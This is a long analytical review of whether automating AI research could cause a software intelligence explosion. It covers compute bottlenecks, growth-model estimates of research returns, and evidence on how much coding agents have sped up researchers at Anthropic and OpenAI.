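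The rest of the case concerns what researchers could do with the same chips:

- They could run smaller experiments and predict from them how an idea would perform at full size.
- They could choose and design experiments better, and stop unpromising ones early.
- They could make every part of the software use the chips more efficiently. An algorithm that needs half the computation lets a lab run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.
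- They could work on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better software around a finished model.

A washing machine factory has no real equivalent to shrinking an experiment, so manufacturing may well overstate the bottleneck in AI.

Someone could still object that only experiments close in size to a lab's largest models matter. More efficient algorithms would not allow more of these experiments, because the largest models would grow too. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson sees no sign that it did.

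These replies depend on abilities that current AI has to different degrees. Today's systems are well suited to making code run faster on a chip, because the results are easy to check. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, made a modest early gain in 2025 by cutting the training time of language models by 1 percent, according to Whitfill and Wu. Choosing better experiments depends on research taste, and people still make most of those choices. Partial automation should therefore ease the compute shortage somewhat, but it can't yet do everything Davidson expects from full automation.

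Davidson estimates only a 10 to 40 percent chance that, even with full automation, effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### Improvements that need large models

Davidson's case for small experiments is weakest if the best ideas show their value only in large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how the benefit of past improvements varies with training compute. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. They estimated a 77-fold advantage at 2017 compute levels.

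They also studied how developers divide training compute between a larger model and more data. Kaplan scaling, an influential recipe from 2020, put too little into data, and the Chinchilla recipe corrected this in 2022. The two perform about equally well in small training runs, but Chinchilla does better in large ones.

The transformer and the Chinchilla recipe account for about 10 of the 12 doublings in training efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues could explain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the other improvements they tested gave the same small benefit at every scale, and together these gave less than a tenfold gain. Their own experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than modern models, so the totals depend on extrapolating far beyond the scales they tested. They did not study reinforcement learning or other recent ways of improving models after initial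 training.

Josephson (2025) reached a similar view in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, using a literature review and tests on a 165-million-parameter model. Three improvements that work at any scale together gave a gain of about 3.5 times, compared with 10 to 50 times or more for improvements that need large models. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, is an example of an improvement that needs large models. Its developers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not a major constraint, and its benefit became clear only as models grew.

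But an improvement that helps large models most may still be visible in small ones. The transformer was 8 times more efficient in a very small experiment, so researchers could have discovered it there without knowing how valuable it would become. The gain from Chinchilla was harder to detect because small runs showed almost no difference. However, later researchers traced part of Kaplan's error to avoidable choices in the small experiments, such as not counting some parameters. Better experimental design would have helped, which is consistent with Davidson's argument.

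The evidence weakens Davidson's point about near-frontier experiments. Josephson observes that the experiments labs consider small have grown enormously. Leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips for tests that are small only compared with their largest training runs. Progress may have continued because these mid-sized experiments kept growing, which could not happen if the stock of chips were fixed. This is less of a problem while labs are still adding chips, as they are under partial automation today.

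Scale also affects how much past progress to credit to researchers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, reports that from 2017 to 2025 efficiency doubled about every 7 months when measured on training runs that grew over time, but only about every 13 months when measured at one small, fixed size. Roughly half of the measured algorithmic progress therefore came from using known algorithms at larger scale, and faster researchers would not have sped up that part.

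This could considerably reduce the effect of labor uplift on overall progress. Greenblatt assumed that two-thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms. If half of that algorithmic progress depends on larger training runs, only a third of AI progress responds to faster researchers, and a labor uplift of 4 speeds up AI progress by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 1.75. But Forethought notes that larger training runs could make entirely new improvements possible, so researchers might find more in the future than the past rate at fixed compute suggests.

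### Why matching human researchers need not cause a jump

Compute also limits how many automated researchers a lab can run. The AI researcher Leo Gao uses this to argue that the first AI able to replace a human researcher would not cause a sudden jump in progress. A lab that divides its budget well gets as much research from its last dollar of salaries as from its last dollar of compute. If an AI can then do a researcher's whole job for a researcher's salary, the lab can buy more research labor at the existing price, but it could already do that by hiring people and had decided that more labor was not worth the money.

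Under Greenblatt's formula, a lab with $100 million would do best to spend $55 million on labor and $45 million on experiment compute. If AI labor costs the same as human labor, neither the best split nor the speed of research changes. If AI labor then falls to half that cost, the lab can buy twice as much of it, and research goes 1.5 times as fast. At a tenth of the cost, research goes 3.5 times as fast. These speeds are upper limits, because the extra workers provide parallel rather than serial uplift.

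Gao acknowledges that real labs don't balance their budgets perfectly. They struggle to identify good candidates, need time to train new staff and have a limited number of managers. A lab short of researchers for these reasons would benefit immediately from AI researchers it could switch on. Gao thinks this effect is too small to justify a tenfold larger workforce, but is less sure whether large groups of AI researchers would work together much better than large groups of people.

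The argument is weaker if AI researchers think much faster than people. A lab can't hire a person who works 30 times as fast at any salary, so a fast AI would be a new kind of labor even at the same cost per unit of work. AI is also unlikely to reach human cost on every task at once. By the time it can do the hardest research tasks, it may have been far cheaper than people at most of the others for years. A lab would then get much of the benefit before full automation, and a forecast that counted AI help only from full automation onward would leave that benefit out.

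## Do diminishing returns use up the gain before automation is complete?

Researchers can find each idea only once. AI labs have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. AI helps researchers get through the remaining ideas faster, so they reach the hard ones sooner. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which grows faster, the research effort AI adds or the effort each further improvement takes.

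### The growth model

Most of this debate uses a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. (Benjamin Jones, a different economist, wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*.) Charles Jones wanted to explain why economic growth had not sped up although the number of researchers had risen for decades. Applied to AI software, the model is

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

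- A is software efficiency. If A doubles, a lab needs half as much computation for the same result.
- R is research effort, which combines labor and experiment compute.
- λ (lambda) measures how much is lost when people work at the same time and duplicate one another's efforts. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, each doubling of A slows progress by 16 percent unless research effort grows.

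*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues, provides evidence that β is above zero. They found that steady progress took more and more research in fields from farming to computer chips. Keeping up the two-year doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to software research. If cumulative research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles r times, so an r of 2 means it quadruples. Progress is steady only when growing effort exactly offsets growing difficulty. In that case, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R, which is how most researchers estimate it.

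### Why a constant uplift gives a temporary boost

Suppose a lab's software efficiency triples every year, with staff and chips growing just fast enough to keep that pace. AI then raises labor uplift from 1 to 4, where it stays. If labor and compute have equal weight, research effort doubles at once. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, the model gives these results:

| Time since the uplift | Pace compared with no uplift | Lead over the old path |
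|---|---|---|
| At once | 1.5 | none |
| 1 year | 1.35 | 5 months |
| 2 years | 1.24 | 9 months |
| 5 years | 1.09 | 14 months |
| Eventually | 1.0 | 18 months |

The pace falls back because the lab uses up ideas faster than before, while its research effort grows no faster. The lab's lead grows to about a year and a half and stays there. If r were 1 instead of 2.4, the lead would never exceed eight months.

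Cunningham and colleagues show that the pace of progress generally depends on how fast research effort is growing, so a one-time increase in effort speeds up progress only temporarily. To stay at 1.5 times the old pace, the lab in this example would need its labor uplift to keep rising by about 60 percent a year, from 4 to 6.4 after one year and to 10 after two. The rough doubling of progress that METR estimated at Anthropic would also fade if AI help stopped growing.

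A forecaster who applies a constant progress multiplier to a milestone ten years away will therefore overstate the effect of today's AI. The error is smaller for a milestone one or two years away, because most of the boost will remain by then.

### When partial automation sustains itself

AI help does grow, because the research improves the AI. To see whether that is enough to keep progress accelerating, hold the lab's chips and human staff fixed, so that only better software can add research effort. Then make three assumptions:

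1. Doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of AI labor the lab can run on its chips.
2. AI does a fixed share f of the labor tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 (the "Cobb-Douglas" case). Doubling AI labor then multiplies total research labor by 2^f.
3. Labor has weight a against experiment compute, as in Greenblatt's formula, where a is 0.55. Multiplying labor by 2^f then multiplies research effort by 2^(f × a).

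Each doubling of software efficiency now has two effects on the pace of progress. The added effort multiplies it by 2^(λ × f × a), and the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress speeds itself up if the first effect is larger, which means that

f × a × r > 1

The next table uses an a of 0.5, a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.25, so r is 2.4.

| Share of labor tasks AI does (f) | f × a × r | Change in pace per doubling of efficiency | Pace after ten doublings |
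|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −16% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.6 | −7% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1.08 | +1.4% | 1.15 |
| 100% | 1.2 | +3.5% | 1.4 |

At 50 percent automation, the lab is below the line, so progress slows with every doubling of efficiency and falls to half its original pace after ten doublings. At 90 percent, the lab is above the line and progress accelerates, but ten doublings, a thousandfold gain in efficiency, raise the pace by only 15 percent.

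AI help can matter on either side of the line, which is at 83 percent in this example. Without any AI, the lab would have slowed to 18 percent of its original pace after ten doublings, so automating half the tasks leaves it nearly three times as fast as it would have been. A forecast for the next few years needs to include that gain.

This is a toy model, and where the line falls depends heavily on its inputs. If a were 0.33, as Ho and Whitfill estimated from research budgets, f × a × r would reach only 0.8 at full automation, and progress would never sustain its own acceleration. The model leaves out limits on training data, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists with compute as something that could slow software progress. It also treats f as constant, although AI keeps taking on new tasks.

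### Complementary tasks raise the bar

Research tasks are probably complements (σ below 1), so extra AI labor becomes less and less useful.

Suppose σ is 0.5 instead of 1 for the lab above the line, with 90 percent of tasks automated, and every task initially gets the same amount of labor. At first, 1 percent more AI labor still raises total research labor by 0.9 percent, and the product that has to exceed 1 is still 1.08. After software efficiency has doubled, 1 percent more AI labor adds only 0.82 percent, and the product falls to 0.98. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, it is 0.57. The acceleration therefore ends before efficiency has doubled, unless AI takes over more of the remaining tasks.

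Tadepalli works out how quickly AI has to improve for the acceleration of research to sustain itself. In this model, better AI has higher efficiency (it does more work per unit of compute on tasks it already performs) and higher capability (it can perform a larger share of tasks). The acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, research still has to wait for people to do their tasks, and if only capability improves, the same amount of AI work is spread over more tasks. Full automation isn't necessary, since people's share of the tasks can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero.

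For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli uses the lengths of the 96 tasks behind the measure to estimate that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. He attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to better software. These estimates put capability returns at 3.45, well above the required 1. However, METR chose those tasks for a benchmark, and a real lab's work may include many more long tasks.

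Efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold, at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times, drawing inputs from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

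The calculation leaves out experiment compute. Giving labor a weight below about 0.93 would bring the central estimate for efficiency under 1, and every estimate of that weight in the debate is far below 0.93. The calculation also treats research taste better than any human's as only an efficiency gain, which could make it too pessimistic.

### Is today's feedback above the line?

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that doesn't require knowing f, a or σ. The product of three quantities must exceed 1: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of AI capabilities to better algorithms. The product f × a × r is a special case.

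Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Doubling algorithmic efficiency has raised a model's score by about 4.5 points. They put the returns to research at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. With those returns, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive to sustain an acceleration. From the productivity gains that engineers report, they estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents came into use. Today's feedback is therefore roughly 60 percent as strong as it needs to be, although they find that it has been getting stronger.

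This result could easily change. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the requirement would drop to about 7 percent per point, and today's feedback would already exceed it. But research effort may be growing much faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort means lower returns, unless algorithmic progress has sped up to match.

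### Estimates of the returns

The most influential estimates come from two reports by Forethought. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast efficiency had improved in several areas of software with how fast research inputs had grown. Davidson and Thomas Houlden built on this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starting from data on computer vision. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied computer chess, where program ratings give an unusually good record of progress.

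| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |

Davidson and Houlden's figure already includes labor's weight, so it corresponds to a × r and the others to r. They reached it in six steps, several of which are guesses:

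| Step | Running estimate |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable, which they value at twice as much as simply having more copies | 2.8 |
| Labs also improve models after the initial training | 4 |
| Experiment compute would no longer grow | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get larger hardware on which to discover new algorithms | 1.7 |
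| Labs will have used up many of the easier ideas by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden assume that software could improve by about ten more powers of ten and that returns fall steadily to zero as it approaches that limit. They expect labs to cover three of those powers of ten by 2030, lowering returns by 0.5. On their central estimate, returns would still be just high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation.

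### Does experiment compute bring the returns below 1?

Ho and Whitfill doubt that any of these estimates can settle the question. In their own estimates for language models and computer vision, they measure research effort by the number of published papers. That count misses ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, the transformer depends on "residual connections", which came from computer vision research.

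A second estimate therefore uses OpenAI's growth after late 2022. Each year, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, and the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. Giving compute a weight of two-thirds puts r just under 1.

A larger problem arises when the supply of chips stops growing. AI can then add only labor, so r has to be multiplied by labor's weight of about one-third. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates then fall below 1, to about 0.6 for language models, 0.4 for computer vision and 0.3 for OpenAI. If compute and labor are strong complements, the feedback loop fails however high r is.

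Davidson and Houlden partly answer this question. Their estimate already includes a reduction to account for fixed compute. They limit that reduction partly because Davidson argues that past progress did not depend on running more experiments near the size of the largest models. They also think experiments are much less of a bottleneck for improvements made after initial training.

The two sides make similar reductions for compute. Davidson and Houlden's two reductions lower their estimate from 4 to 1.7, or by nearly 60 percent, while Ho and Whitfill cut theirs by two-thirds. Most of the remaining gap comes from Davidson and Houlden's two upward steps, which nearly triple their estimate. Without those steps, their figure would be about 0.6 even before adjusting for the loss of easy ideas. Applying the same steps to Ho and Whitfill's figure for computer vision would raise it from 0.4 to about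 1.2.

The dispute therefore depends largely on how much research benefits from smarter AI researchers compared with more of them. Davidson and Houlden base their doubling on small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. When they counted only efficiency and left out gains in capability, they estimated returns between 1 and 2. They did not reduce this estimate to account for fixed compute, so it does not answer Ho and Whitfill's objection. Ho and Whitfill accept that smarter researchers could raise returns a great deal, but see little evidence on the size of the effect. They add that intelligence may have improved much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower the returns if progress were measured by intelligence.

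They also question the growth model, which Jones designed for economies where research inputs grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply those inputs by orders of magnitude. The model has no hard limit on how much work can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it allows almost unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

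Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of historical data. They propose giving researchers random compute budgets, measuring the gains from better training data separately from those due to better algorithms, and testing how well ideas that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. If most progress came from better data, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely. They acknowledge that almost no one outside the leading labs could afford tests at the scale of the largest models.

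### A forecast that starts from full automation

Davidson and Houlden's best-known estimate is a chance of about 60 percent that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into less than one at about 20 percent. Both estimates assume full automation has already happened. The simulation starts with the lab from Forethought's interviews, where 30 fast-thinking copies have replaced each researcher, and holds compute constant from then on.

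Software progress immediately speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It then accelerates or slows depending on the returns. At the median returns of 1.2, it accelerates at first, then slows once efficiency has improved by a few powers of ten and returns have fallen below 1. "Three years of progress" means three years at the recent pace of software and compute combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that pace to software, so software alone must deliver six years of its usual gains.

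Forecasters therefore can't use the 60 percent to predict how fast progress will be while people still do part of the research, or when full automation will arrive. To estimate the chance of such an explosion by 2030, they have to multiply the 60 percent by the chance that a lab fully automates its research early enough.

Davidson and Houlden ran a version with a gradual start, in which AI first adds 10 percent to the pace of software progress and its contribution grows over five years to the level expected from full automation. This version simulates the easier ideas being used up along the way, so they started it with returns of 1.7 instead of 1.2 and set the limits of software further away. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one barely changed, at 59 percent, while the chance of fitting in ten years rose from 17 to 32 percent. They attribute the rise to the more favorable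 starting values. Progress under partial automation uses up some of the later gain in this version without preventing the explosion, but only because the simulation assumes that AI's contribution keeps growing until automation is complete.

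## How much faster do AI researchers work with today's AI?

Nobody has directly measured labor uplift inside an AI lab. To measure it, a lab would have to take AI away from a randomly chosen group of its technical staff for months and compare what they achieved with what the rest did. Forecasters instead rely on trials with outside developers, companies' records of what their agents do, counts of code, and surveys.

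Researchers' expectations were modest until recently. All eight researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected automation over the next five years to come mainly in engineering work, such as coding and debugging. Two expected AI to help only a little. Two others predicted that agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, which could automate half or more of their work. Six of the eight doubted that AI would soon manage test tasks such as adding sparse attention to an existing model or tracking down a difficult bug.

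By 2026, agents at the leading labs were doing much of what the two optimists had predicted. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. These figures don't measure how much faster research labor has become.

### Trials with software developers

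METR ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers from February to June 2025. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

The tools in that trial are now long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

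| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both results from the second trial are statistically compatible with no effect. But METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because developers left out the tasks that AI helps with most. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

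A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out a few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take 3.8 hours each and three take one hour each. AI reduces the total time by 26 percent, but if the developer keeps the three tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, it will show a reduction of only 5 percent.

Agents also made it harder to record how long a task took, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran or used several agents at once. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), recent models speed developers up substantially, but this trial design can no longer reliably measure by how much.

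METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all their tasks or on none. This would prevent developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect differences.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how much faster people complete coding tasks. If coding is half of a researcher's job and AI makes it 1.22 times faster, labor uplift is about 1.1. The participants worked on open-source projects, so the results may not carry over to AI labs, where staff use newer models and far more computing power.

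### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI published its first report on research acceleration in September 2026, and OpenAI followed it in November with a second, *The jagged frontier*. Between them, agent use grew very quickly:

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent running time, in eight-hour workdays | 3.1 per human workday | 5.7 per researcher per day |
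| Agent use by the median researcher, per day | More than $600 | $2,400 |
| Agent use by the heaviest users, per day | More than $7,000 at the 90th percentile | Up to $23,000 |

The October figures for running time and median use come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The $23,000 figure comes from Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The dollar amounts are what outside customers would pay for the same use, not what it costs OpenAI.

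These figures measure activity rather than research value. The 3.1 workdays also include the running time of agents that other agents start, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. Spending is a slightly better guide to value if researchers weigh the cost against other uses of the money, but a company that wants its staff to adopt agents may not ask them to make that comparison.

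Some of OpenAI's other records relate more directly to research. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although available compute had also grown significantly. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments reported falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. Agents therefore seem to save some time for both the people who gave this help and those who needed it.

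### How often the agents succeed

The November report also covers how often agents completed delegated tasks without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

If each check takes half an hour, the earlier formula for unreliable agents gives a modest speed-up at these rates. For a three-hour task, the rise from 23 to 46 percent increases the speed-up from 1.1 to 1.4. For a six-hour task, the rise from 13 to 35 percent has almost the same effect.

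The true saving is probably larger, because people can often correct an agent partway through a task it would otherwise fail. People intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's September report counted as successes. A researcher who spends 20 minutes redirecting an agent on a six-hour task still saves most of a working day. A good estimate of uplift would require knowing both the number and length of the interventions.

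Success also depends heavily on the type of task. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

The overall success rate can therefore rise even if the agents get no better at anything. Suppose researchers delegate only these two types of task. If monitoring grows from a quarter of the tasks to three-quarters, the agents' success rate rises from 39 to 66 percent. OpenAI's task mix did change during 2026, and monitoring was one of the categories that grew most noticeably. The success rate can also fall while the agents improve, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks. Sorting tasks by length only partly controls for these changes in the task mix, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

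At Anthropic, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded, and Anthropic classifies tasks differently from OpenAI, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic's agents are twice as reliable as OpenAI's.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead tracks the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, again partly using Claude's ratings. If the weights reflect how people spent their time before AI, fully automating that 26 percent would give an uplift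 of about 1.35 under Amdahl's law. Any larger uplift would have to come from Claude's help with the other 74 percent, or from people shifting their time toward work that AI speeds up.

### What eight times as much code implies

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic describes the comparison period in more than one way, but output per person was steady throughout those four years. It began to rise in 2025, reaching 2.5 times the earlier level in the fourth quarter and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

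In July 2026, Kwa estimated the labor uplift that the eightfold increase implies. The simplest version assumes that coding took half of people's time before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that σ between coding and other work is 1. Labor uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Surprisingly, the answer hardly changes with σ. For each value, Kwa worked out how much faster coding must have become for people to produce eight times as much code after adjusting how they spend their time. That speed-up then determines the uplift:

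| σ | Coding speed-up | Share of time now spent coding | Other work done, compared with before | Labor uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 1.7 times | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 1.4 times | 2.80 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | the same | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 0.3 times | 2.91 |

Extra code is worth less if coding and other work are complements than if they are substitutes. But with complements, people spend much less time coding and get more other work done, while with substitutes, they cut back on other work to write the extra code. At an eightfold increase in code, these two effects almost cancel.

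This is a mathematical coincidence. The effects cancel most closely when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4. With a twentyfold increase, the same calculation would give an uplift of 3.4 if σ is 0.5 and 6.0 if σ is 2. If code output keeps growing, it will therefore become a less precise guide to uplift.

Kwa also uses the rise in code output to estimate σ. If people needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most have doubled, since researchers would soon have had no use for more. An eightfold rise with σ at 0.5 would require coding to be 23 times faster and to take only 17 percent of people's time. Kwa thinks the speed-up is smaller and the time share larger, which would put σ above 0.5. This assumes that people write only as much code as is worthwhile, so someone confident that σ is low could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff write too much.

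The estimate also treats all code alike, although AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. When Kwa modeled the two separately, labor uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

### Is the extra code worth as much?

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their completed changes had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central estimate. At that rate, Anthropic's eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and labor uplift falls to about 2.

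This correction may be too large for 2026. Output per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level almost entirely after AI had begun writing most of the company's code, so wordiness can explain much of that rise only if newer models are considerably wordier than older ones. Kwa's impression is that they are not. But people who produce code very quickly may stop reading it closely, which lets needless lines accumulate.

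Some of the extra code may also do something new that barely matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and a complete rework of a project's statistics for one check. If AI makes such code 20 times faster to write, it is worth writing even when it is only a twentieth as valuable as ordinary code, but each line still adds one to the count of lines written. The formula already allows for some fall in the value of extra code, so it needs further correction only if the value falls faster than it assumes.

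Other new code is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. This shouldn't be counted as four years of labor saved, because Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to do it.

Researchers may also spend too much time coding, because coding with AI can be more enjoyable than planning or reading, and managers can see code more easily than careful thought. Suppose researchers raised the share of their time spent coding from 50 to 75 percent just because they liked it. They would do half as much of everything else, and with σ at 1, an eightfold rise in code would imply an uplift of 2 instead of 2.8.

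The share of the job that coding took before AI matters at least as much as any of these objections. Kwa set it at 50 percent because that was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable, but acknowledges substantial uncertainty. The next table shows the uplift for other shares, with σ at 1:

| Increase in useful code | Coding was 30% of the job | Coding was 50% | Coding was 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
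| 8 times (every line counts fully) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4 times (AI code is 1.83 times as wordy) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.7 times (1.5 times as wordy, and half is nearly worthless) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Anthropic could narrow this range with records it probably has. Time-use data from before and after agents arrived would show what share of time went to coding and how that share has changed. Comparing samples of human and AI code that do the same job would show how much longer the AI code is.

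These figures all assume that AI helps only with coding. If it also makes the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, Kwa's simplest estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's overall estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

### What researchers say about their own productivity

Researchers' own estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded most of the work people do only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, but thought it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff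 did their core work several times faster.

The code figures from the same quarter show a 5.8-fold increase, which implies a smaller uplift of about 2.4 if coding was half the job and AI helped with nothing else. For the fourfold figure to be right, people would also have had to get 2.8 times as much done outside coding.

AI does help with some of that other work. Anthropic took 129 moments when researchers had taken an unproductive detour and asked Claude models to propose the next step. A Claude judge that could see how each session turned out rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64 percent of the time. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose badly, so the test shows little about whose judgment is better in general. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's researchers were still criticizing their agents' research judgment and complaining of "AI slop". A 2.8-fold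 gain outside coding therefore looks too high for March.

METR's first trial gives another reason for caution, because its developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.4. They believed they were 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it, but they were 0.84 times as fast. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold figure by that factor gives about 2.8, close to Kwa's simplest estimate. The match may well be a coincidence, because some of the developers' error came from inexperience with AI tools, which Anthropic's staff use all day.

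Heavy users no longer have recent experience of working without AI to compare against. One Anthropic employee had not written any code by hand for about five months. People may also remember how quickly an agent produced something and forget how long they spent checking it. Employees of an AI company also have reasons to think well of its product, even when they answer honestly.

Surveys elsewhere produced lower numbers. Kwa reports that a wide range of engineers and researchers surveyed by METR put their uplift at around 2 on average. At OpenAI, 101 people answered a hypothetical question about how many colleagues they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 percent of the team. If respondents were comparing this with having no agents at all, the median answer implies that 60 percent of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team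 without them. That is a parallel uplift of about 1.7, and the serial uplift would be smaller.

Asking respondents about giving up colleagues is useful because it makes them weigh AI against something they value. But they may be reluctant to imagine losing teammates, and a team that suddenly lost 40 percent of its members would also lose knowledge that agents could not replace in three months.

### The range

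The evidence is consistent with a labor uplift of about 1.5 to 4 for technical staff at Anthropic in mid-2026, most likely 2 to 3. An uplift below 1.5 would require assuming either that AI code is very wordy, much of it is nearly worthless and AI hardly helps with anything else, or that coding was a much smaller part of the job than Kwa assumed. An uplift near 4 would require either taking the staff's own estimates at face value, or assuming that coding took up most of their time before AI and that nearly all the new code is useful.

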